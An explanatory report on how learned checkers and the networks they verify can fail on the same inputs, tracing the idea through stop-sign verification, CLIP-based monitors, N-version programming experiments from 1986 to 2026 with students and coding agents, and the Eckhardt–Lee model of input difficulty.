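# Correlated errors between learned specifications and the models they check

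## What is a learned specification, and why does it matter whether it fails with the model it checks?

A learned specification is a trained model used in place of a written definition of correct or safe behaviour. Engineers usually check software against a written specification, a statement of what the software should do for each input that is precise enough to test against or use in a proof. For many tasks now given to neural networks, nobody knows how to write one. No formula over pixel values picks out the images that contain a stop sign, and no rule over strings of words picks out a chatbot's harmful answers. But a developer can train a network to recognise stop signs or harmful answers, and use its outputs as the standard that another network has to meet.

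The checker is a trained network that judges the behaviour of another trained network, the checked model. Both make mistakes. If only one of them errs on an input, the two will often conflict, and a person can look at the case and find out which was wrong. If both err on the same input (a coincident failure), the check may pass, and then nothing draws attention to the input. Two accurate networks can fail together often or almost never, and one cannot tell which from their accuracies alone.

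### The stop-sign property

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gave an early and very clear account of the idea. The paper is about formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a network has some property for all inputs in a set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Verifiers mostly handled properties that could be written as simple constraints on a network's input and output numbers, for instance that tiny changes to an image leave its label unchanged. "The car must decelerate when a stop sign appears" can't be written that way, because it would require describing the essential features of every stop sign in terms of pixels. Anyone who could do that could program a detector directly, without machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same observation about correctness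 in general.

Xie and colleagues put a network into the specification. The driving network f takes a picture from the front camera and outputs a command (left, right, accelerate or decelerate). A separate network g takes the same picture and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign. The property is that f must output "decelerate" whenever g outputs "yes".

To prove it, a verifier represents every neuron of f and g as a variable, with an equation relating it to the neurons that feed it. It gives both networks the same image and adds the condition that would violate the property, that g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". Then a constraint solver searches for values that satisfy all the equations and conditions. Any solution gives an image that breaks the property. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property holds for every possible image, including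 images no camera will ever take.

The verifier's proof is about g's output, and real stop signs don't appear in the equations. If g outputs "no" for a sign half covered by a branch, the property places no constraint on f, so f can drive past the sign and the proof still holds.

### When both networks are wrong

For images that do contain a stop sign, there are four cases.

| | g right: detects the sign | g wrong: misses the sign |
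|---|---|---|
| **f right: decelerates** | Property holds | Property holds, and g's miss does no harm |
| **f wrong: does not decelerate** | Property fails, and the verifier can find the image | Property holds, and the failure stays hidden |

The bottom right cell is the shared miss, the dangerous case.

A false alarm occurs when g outputs "yes" and there is no sign. If nothing else calls for braking and f correctly drives on, the verifier reports a violation. A developer who looks at the image will see that g was wrong, though checking takes time. It does more damage if the developer retrains f until the violation goes away without looking at the image, because f then learns to brake for nothing. If a proof shows that the property holds on every image, f decelerates wherever g outputs "yes", including on g's false alarms. When g misses a sign, however, the property allows f to miss it too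 but doesn't require it to.

How large is the bottom right cell? Let p_f be the probability that f fails to decelerate at a real stop sign, and p_g the probability that g misses it, both over the signs a car actually meets. Then

P(f and g both fail) = p_f × p_g + Cov(f fails, g fails).

The covariance is the probability that f and g both fail minus the product of their individual failure probabilities. Failures are independent when knowing that g missed a sign does not change the probability that f failed at it. In that case the covariance is zero and the joint probability equals the product.

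If each network fails on 1% of signs and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of signs, or one in 10,000. If the failures always coincide, both fail on 1%, or one in 100. The checker's coverage, the share of f's failures it catches, is 99% if the failures are independent and zero if they always coincide. A correlation of 0.1 between the failures (the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) would be considered weak in most fields, but it raises the joint rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure, and lowers coverage to 89%. When failures are rare, the product of their rates is tiny, so even a small covariance can far exceed it. The covariance can also be negative, in which case the checker catches more failures than independence predicts.

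Training two networks separately does not guarantee that the covariance is zero. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the corresponding assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and they rejected it based on their data.

### What a successful proof leaves over

Suppose the developer repairs f until the verifier proves the property for every image. Wherever g detects a sign, f now decelerates. Any failure of f that remains at a real stop sign must therefore lie among the signs g misses, and so

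remaining failure rate of f = p_g × P(f fails, given that g misses).

If g still misses 1% of signs, and f fails on those signs at the 1% rate it had overall before the repair, the remaining failure rate is 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement. If f fails on every sign g misses, the remaining rate is 1%, so the repair and proof have removed no failures, but the verifier's output is the same as in the first case.

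The proof guarantees that f fails on real signs no more often than g misses them, however their errors are related. To claim a lower failure rate, a developer needs to know how f behaves on the signs g misses. The verifier computes neither this nor g's miss rate, which has to come from an ordinary test on labelled images. If g never outputs "yes", the property is true of any f.

After a successful repair, f fails only where g does, so the two networks cannot fail independently unless f no longer fails at all. The optimistic 0.01% assumes that f and g failed independently before the repair and that the repair did not change f's behaviour on the signs g misses. Retraining could improve that behaviour by making f better at handling signs in general. But if g also supplied the training labels, f might learn to drive past exactly the signs g misses.

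### The advice and the experiments

To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on a different dataset from the one used for f. They would also prefer a different architecture and different hyperparameters (training settings). They suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply specification networks. That would separate g from the developer of f, but if a whole industry used a single g, every car verified against it would have the same possible gaps. Their paper does not test whether different data or a different architecture reduces the errors the two networks share.

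The paper's own experiments followed the advice only in part. They used two public image collections, MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and ten of the 43 kinds of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training images in total. The property closest to the stop-sign example was that if g recognises an image as class c, f must output c. For the digits, f and g both had three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For the traffic signs, f had three layers of twelve neurons and g had three layers of five. Another property compares two networks "of different architecture", but the layer sizes listed for the pair are the same. The paper describes no separate training data for g in either task.

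The verifier proved the class property for all the traffic-sign networks. On the digits, it found counterexamples in every run except one, which hit the half-hour time limit. The researchers hadn't trained the networks to satisfy the property, and they suspect the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because they had shrunk the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The results serve their stated purpose of showing that existing verification tools can handle properties of this kind, but they don't provide an estimate of safety. The researchers report no miss rate for g, so nobody can turn the traffic-sign proofs into a failure rate for f.

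Xie and colleagues also used a learned specification to judge which images count. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and a poor reproduction suggests that the input is unlike the training data. They restricted a property to images that an autoencoder reproduced well. The counterexamples they show for MNIST then looked like digits, instead of the random noise that often appeared without the restriction. This is a clear gain for debugging, but the same dependence returns. The proof doesn't cover unusual real images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, and one would expect f to be weak on unusual images.

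### A checker that reads the checked model's own embedding

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach, which kept the checker much less separate from the model it checked. The checker was CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its input. A concept such as "metallic" is represented by a direction in the space of these embeddings, found by averaging over several captions that mention it. The checked model was ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which sorted pictures into ten classes. A typical property was that if ResNet18 outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears".

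They fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication and a constant shift) from ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's, and looked for the concepts in the mapped embedding. The proof then involves only the map and ResNet18's last layer, and the solver finishes in a few seconds. If they had run CLIP on the image itself, the verifier would have had to analyze CLIP's entire image encoder along with the classifier, which they judged a major obstacle.

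The drawback is that the check can use only the image features that ResNet18's own encoder preserves. Mangal and colleagues give an example in which ResNet18 labels a picture of a plane "ship". CLIP correctly labels it "plane" when given the picture itself, but "ship" when given ResNet18's embedding through the map. CLIP therefore repeats the error because its input comes from the model being checked. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning the map gives each concept, and that the properties held only in small regions of the embedding space.

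*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports results for the same kind of pair on a test set of about 5,000 images. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of them, and CLIP, run directly on the images, misclassified 18 of those 163. CLIP's overall error rate was 1.21%, so independent failures would have produced only about 2 shared errors. In terms of the formula, both networks failed on roughly 0.36% of images, of which the product of their error rates accounts for 0.04 percentage points and the covariance for the remaining 0.32. The two networks differ in architecture and training data, much as Xie and colleagues recommend. However, 18 is a small count, and some of those images may have wrong or ambiguous labels, which would make both networks look mistaken when neither was.

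CLIP did considerably worse when it worked through the map from ResNet18's embedding. Of the 145 images it classified correctly by itself, it got 61 wrong this way. So the checker was wrong on at least 61 of ResNet18's 163 errors (37%) when it shared the embedding, compared with 18 (11%) when it had the image. An imperfect map could have caused some of the 61 even where the embedding held the needed information. Also, with ten classes, two wrong answers can differ from each other, so comparing labels might catch part of either group.

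Hu and colleagues use the map because it takes little computation, whereas they consider CLIP too heavy to run alongside a deployed classifier. Their lightweight monitor, which relies on the map, flagged 16% of held-out misclassifications overall. That figure seems inconsistent with the detection rates reported for individual classes, which range from 50% to 100%, though each of these must be based on only a few images.

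### What has followed

Both methods are early work, demonstrated on small networks or on a single classifier. Later research has taken up parts of each. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose using CLIP as a monitor that tracks requirements over a sequence of images. In their example, a rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone, and "cone encountered" counts as true when the similarity between the image and a caption exceeds 0.4. They call it a research idea and give no error rate for the monitor.

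The tools for proofs about several networks have improved more tangibly. In 2022, Xie and colleagues had to modify an existing verifier, Marabou, to load f and g together. In 2025, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues complained in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field's standard format could still refer to only one network at a time. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new version of the format that allows several networks in one query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track of this year's contest came with a specification in the new version. The winning tool computes bounds on each neuron's value and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. A stop-sign property over f and g is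 therefore much easier to state than it was in 2022. Better tools prove more such properties, on larger networks, but they don't change p_g or the covariance.

Neider has since joined a broader agenda for cars, drones and robots that contain large pretrained models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists neuro-symbolic verification as one way to state properties that span neural and symbolic parts. But it recommends using large models as constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles, and reserving formal proof for the parts of a system whose correctness somebody can specify and check independently. That is sensible where such a specification exists, but there is none for recognising a stop sign, which is why anyone would train g.

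## Do separately written programs fail independently?

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the hope that separately written programs would make different mistakes. Several people or teams write versions of a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority output. Hardware engineers already used triplicate parts this way, because parts that wear out at random seldom wear out together. But software fails because of design mistakes, so the versions have to differ, since three copies of one program would fail on the same inputs.

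Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million, so the vote fails over 300 times less often than a single version. If they always fail together, the vote fails as often as a single version. The benefit of voting depends on the same covariance that determines how much a learned checker catches.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists systems that already relied on multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals and points around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. Some advocates also expected savings, arguing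 that each version would need less testing if the vote masked its errors. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing software by accepting any output on which two versions agreed.

All of this assumed that versions rarely fail together. Earlier experiments had either not tested that assumption or found shared errors without being designed to measure them.

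### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a small missile-defence program in Pascal. The program read up to 100 radar points, evaluated fifteen mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values. A run counted as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

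Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, all graduate students or final-year undergraduates, each wrote a version of the program. The researchers told them not to discuss the project and answered questions by e-mail. Every version had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each version got a different set, because using the same set for all of them would have filtered out common faults. All the programs used the same supplied function to compare real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures.

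The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project. They estimated that a million inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. At least three failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

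Some coincident failures would occur even if the versions failed independently. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate from its own count. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives the probability that no version fails on an input. A similar calculation gives the probability that exactly one fails. The remainder, P, is the probability that two or more fail, and over n inputs the expected number of coincident failures is nP. With the published counts this comes to about 127, the figure that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also gives. The test statistic compares it with the observed number K:

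z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The denominator is the amount by which the count would typically vary by chance, here about 11. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51. (Working backwards from that value gives an expected count of 126, so there is a small rounding difference somewhere.)

The excess is even larger for bigger groups of versions. If versions failed independently, the same calculation gives about 0.5 inputs per million on which three or more would fail, compared with the 704 observed.

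The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, where independence predicts 0.3 shared failures. If version 20 had been used to check version 8, it would have caught an error only when the two wrong outputs differed. Versions 22 and 6 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that independence predicts. The failure rates of two programs in this collection therefore do not show whether they fail nearly independently or whether one never fails without the other.

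### The shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them appeared in two or more programs. In the first analysis, every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities, which makes it hard to attribute these faults to one department's teaching.

Faults that appeared in only one program were often slips. One programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j] in a function call, which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were subtler, and Knight and Leveson describe two of them.

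Several conditions require the program to compare angles. Four programmers compared their cosines instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. But near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes, so at limited precision a program can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program. Surprisingly, two of the programs failed on the same input for this reason only eight times.

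Another part of the task is to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to compute the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, which means that point lies between the other two, or if it is zero, which means the other two lie in the same direction from it. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, since the rest of their code differed. The first program failed on all 37 inputs on which the second failed.

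Programs that share a mistake therefore do not always fail together. The follow-up study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), located the fault behind each failure and showed that programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors, but their programs still failed on the same inputs because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program, which theorists express as a difficulty function. Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such failures.

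Another explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that testing is less likely to catch shared faults than random slips. A random slip is likely to show up when the programmer compiles or tests the program, but a misconception about geometry is more likely to survive, because a programmer who overlooks a special case will probably not test for it either.

They doubted that the specification was to blame. It had been corrected after the earlier project, and they thought none of the common faults came from an ambiguity in it. But they had supplied the specification themselves, and all 27 programmers worked from it. According to The Shape of Code, people often suggest that a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of the effect.

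### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise and attributed the results to N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990.

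The complaint about students is reasonable, but it also applies to the critics' main experiment, in which the UCLA programmers were students working in pairs and paid for twelve weeks in the summer. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience, and that person's program still had failures that correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson also suggested that students might make more random errors than professionals, which would make their programs fail more independently, but neither side had data on this.

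Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for such software, but pointed out that the students had also tested their own programs and that the results were good, with the average version failing on 0.07% of inputs. The figure was 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind correlated failures.

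The critics' most important claim was that their own results were different. At UCLA, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection found six that were unrelated to each other.

This does not show that the programs failed independently. The UCLA researchers counted identical faults, but the vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. They published no failure rates or test of independence. If anything, the proportion of identical faults was higher after acceptance than before, as one would expect if testing mostly removes unshared faults. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which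 left few design choices on which the teams could differ. Their own specification was six pages long and stated only what the program had to do.

Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the coincident errors are similar. If two programs fail with different outputs, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no output when it should. They are right about a flight-control program that must keep running. Joseph's objection is stronger when the second program only raises an alarm, as on the A310. But the objection would still need evidence that wrong outputs usually differ, and when the output that matters is a single yes or no, two wrong outputs are always the same.

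Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the narrow question. They claimed only that programs did not fail independently on the problem they studied, and nothing the critics produced contradicts that. More experiments were needed to settle whether a stricter process would bring programs closer to independence.

### The same aircraft program, twice

NASA funded one such experiment, which began in 1985, and both Knight and Kelly took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analyses its twenty versions of a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified the versions. The development process was more controlled this time, and each version went through over a thousand certification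 tests, but the results on more than 900,000 inputs again led the researchers to reject the hypothesis that versions fail independently. As many as eight versions failed on the same input.

The critics' best evidence comes from a 2002 experiment in which 34 teams of four students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same aircraft program from a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that 30 of the programs never failed on 100,000 inputs. The other four failed 2,760, 1,351, 618 and 2 times. There were 57 coincident failures, compared with about 62 expected if the programs had failed independently.

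That total looks like independence only because positive and negative dependence between individual pairs happen to cancel. The programs with 618 and 1,351 failures failed together 25 times, compared with 8 expected under independence. The programs with 618 and 2,760 failures never failed together, although 17 joint failures would be expected. Only four programs failed, and one of them contained answers hard-coded for particular test data, so this is weak evidence about what a careful process achieves in general. It does show that good specifications and better-trained programmers can make coincident failures rare, mostly by making all failures rare.

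A vote of three would be about 460 times as reliable as a single program, which is a large improvement but far below the 15,000 times that Cai and colleagues calculated. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each failing pair belonged to only one trio, but each pair belongs to 32.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming remained a niche method for decades, partly because each extra version cost as much as the first. AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a description in ordinary language, have removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents Knight and Leveson's specification word for word.

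They used 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and asked each model to write the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer releases have since overtaken. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Most of the rejected attempts produced no program or one that crashed immediately, and only four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against a new reference program.

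Twenty-seven programs never failed, including all eleven admitted from OpenAI's Codex. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence (z = 29.20). Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

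Most of this comes from a mistake about circles. Three of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle enclosing them. For two of these conditions, many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no obtuse angle, but the circumcircle can be much larger if the triangle is flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred midway between the first two, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

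The published totals exactly match what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten more. A majority vote of three programs then fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three are among the 18, as they are in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios, or 31%. A single program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, so voting lowered the chance of being affected by the main shared failure only from 37.5% to 31%.

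Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller group of failures better than it fits the circle mistake. Two conditions involve comparing angles at limited precision, and the specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles to compute. Programs from one Gemini model computed a different angle from the reference program and got different answers in borderline cases. Four students in 1984 had also made mistakes with angle comparisons at limited precision. The circle mistake, however, is a geometry error and would still be an error under a clearer specification. The agents may have picked it up from overlapping training data, which the researchers list as a possible confounder but did not test.

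### One bad program and the expected count

In 1986 the observed number of coincident failures was about ten times the expected number, and in 2026 it was 3.7 times. The ratio depends heavily on a single program, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that the agents' programs were closer to independence.

The worst of the 48 programs failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Because it failed so often, it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected if the programs failed independently. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while at least 419 coincident failures remain, so the ratio of observed to expected rises from 3.7 to more than 13. The ratio also varies between languages because the expected number does. Each language had 419 coincident failures, but independence predicts 24 for the Python programs, 5 for Rust and fewer than 3 for Pascal,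 so the ratio ranges from 17 to 155.

Version 22 had a similar effect in 1986, when it accounted for about 90 of the 127 expected coincidences. Knight and Leveson did not publish how many of the 1,255 observed coincidences involved it, so nobody can correct the 1986 ratio in the same way. The z-statistic has the same weakness, and it also grows with the number of inputs. It is good for deciding whether independence fails, but not for comparing how badly it fails in different experiments.

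The effect of voting is easier to compare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated it for the 1986 programs by averaging over all possible trios, and Ron and colleagues did the same for their own programs.

| Per million inputs | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
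| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Part of that due to the worst program | 90 | 85 |
| Mean failures, single program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Single program, without the worst | 354 | 173 |
| Vote of three, without the worst | 32 | 123 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but they gained much less from voting. Voting cut failures 19-fold for the students' programs in 1986 and threefold for the agents' programs in 2026. The last figure in the table follows from the overlaps described above and is not in the 2026 paper. Without the worst program, voting would have cut the agents' failures only from 173 to 123, so most of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. The students' mistakes were more varied, and voting still cut their failures elevenfold without their worst program.

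Ron and colleagues regard their result as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. The reduction from 387 to 131 is useful to a developer who does not know which programs are good. But 27 of the programs were flawless, and the developer might do better to spend the effort on finding one of them.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The 2026 results described so far all concern one missile-defence program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, covering 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most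 models, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

Their statistic compares two programs at a time. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is E = F₁F₂/T. With O as the observed number,

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

Suppose each program fails three of ten tests. Then E is 0.9 and √V is 0.7, so Z is 3 if they fail the same three tests and −1.3 if they have no failures in common. Because the formula takes each program's number of failures as given, a pair of bad programs doesn't get a high Z merely for failing a lot.

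The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise occurred because there were more edge cases than ordinary tests, and Z grows with the number of tests, T, even if the correlation between the two programs' failures stays the same. Dividing Z by √(T − 1) gives that correlation. With ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem, the averages correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.7 and 0.8. Both are far larger than the correlation of 0.1 that multiplied the joint failure rate of two 1%-error networks by eleven. Some of the correlation arises because certain tests are harder for every program, which the formula ignores.

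The researchers also measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered. They called a program reliable on a problem if it passed every test, and calculated

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

Voting among three programs achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 0.27 of the expected gain with three programs and 0.24 with five.

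Mixing models helped far more than other kinds of variety. With three programs, mixing languages delivered 0.44 of the gain, compared with 0.37 for a single language, and mixing prompts delivered 0.44, compared with 0.41 for a single prompt. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and trios drawn from them delivered 0.59 of the gain. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone. Its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

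Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which required reasoning about how values were arranged on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs had the same underlying defect. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Similarly, the collinearity fault of 1984 was a single oversight that caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. Two programs that fail differently on a small set of tests may still rest on the same misconception, and more tests could reveal failures in common.

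### What each side can claim

Knight and Leveson were right that one cannot multiply programs' failure rates to calculate how often they fail together. If the 1986 programs failed independently, a vote of three would fail about once per million inputs, but it failed 37 times. For the agents' programs, the same calculation predicts about 0.3 failures, and there were 131, more than 400 times as many.

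The vote still removed about 95% of the average program's failures in 1986 and 66% in 2026. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean the method should never be used, only that its reliability might be lower than the theory predicted. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version, but no agreement on its size and no way to defend the assumption of independence.

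The size of the improvement is hard to predict even for programs of known quality. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions are a better investment than one very good one, because the advantage of voting grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested whether the advantage grows this way by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one by one. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then climbed to more than 40-fold. In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from twofold to 64-fold depending on how many sensors had failed, and it tended to be smallest where the programs were most reliable.

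How much correlated failure matters depends on what the redundancy is for. A vote that removes most failures is worth having in a system with a good backup. But critical systems in commercial aircraft must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and ordinary tests can't directly confirm a rate that low. N-version programming was attractive because it offered a way to reach that rate by multiplying the modest failure rates of separate programs. The experiments rule out that multiplication unless someone has measured how the particular programs fail together.

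## Why do separately built versions fail on the same inputs?

Programmers working separately can still find the same inputs hard. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. In the model, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers never communicate.

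### A population of possible versions

Nobody knows in advance which program a team will write or which faults it will contain, so Eckhardt and Lee treat developing a version as a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might write from one specification. Each program is deterministic, so it is either always right or always wrong on a given input x. The randomness comes from which program is drawn and which input arrives during use.

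The difficulty function θ(x), which Eckhardt and Lee called the intensity of coincident errors, is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x. If 30% of the programs in the population fail on x, then θ(x) = 0.3. An input is "difficult" if many versions get it wrong, whether because of subtle geometry, a confusing sentence in the specification or a gap in what the programmers learned at university.

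Separate development means the two draws are independent. For any fixed x, learning that the first version fails on x doesn't change the probability that the second one does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². This assumption is generous, since few real projects keep their teams this separate.

### Isolation does not give independent failures

In use, the input varies too. Let X be an input picked at random, with common inputs more likely than rare ones, and let E stand for the average over such inputs. A single version fails with probability E[θ(X)], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ(X)²]. The variance of any quantity equals the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

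P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of θ, is the covariance between the two versions' failures, which also determined how many of the driving network's misses the stop-sign detector would catch. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs. Separately developed versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all those inputs are equally hard.

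If one version fails on an input, that input is probably one of the harder ones, so a second version is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the other 99% have θ = 0.001. Then

P(one version fails) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%,

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If the versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.00599², or about 0.0036%, of inputs. They fail together about 70 times as often. About 83% of a version's failures fall on the hard inputs, where the second version has a 50% chance of failing too. A second version used as a checker therefore catches only 58% of the first version's failures, although it is right on 99.4% of all inputs.

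A majority vote helps even less. At least two of three versions fail on half of the hard inputs, exactly as often as a single version does, so voting lowers the overall failure rate only from 0.60% to 0.50%. Adding more versions hardly helps. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6, voting would increase failures on them, and adding more versions would increase failures further, because most versions would be wrong. The coding agents' circle mistake came fairly close to this point, so voting did little against it.

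The excess depends on how much θ varies across inputs, and the average of θ is a poor guide to it. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, equally likely condition. Both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. They also consider a population of very good programs, in which the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. A vote of five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. To get below one failure per billion inputs, a developer would need seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough under independence.

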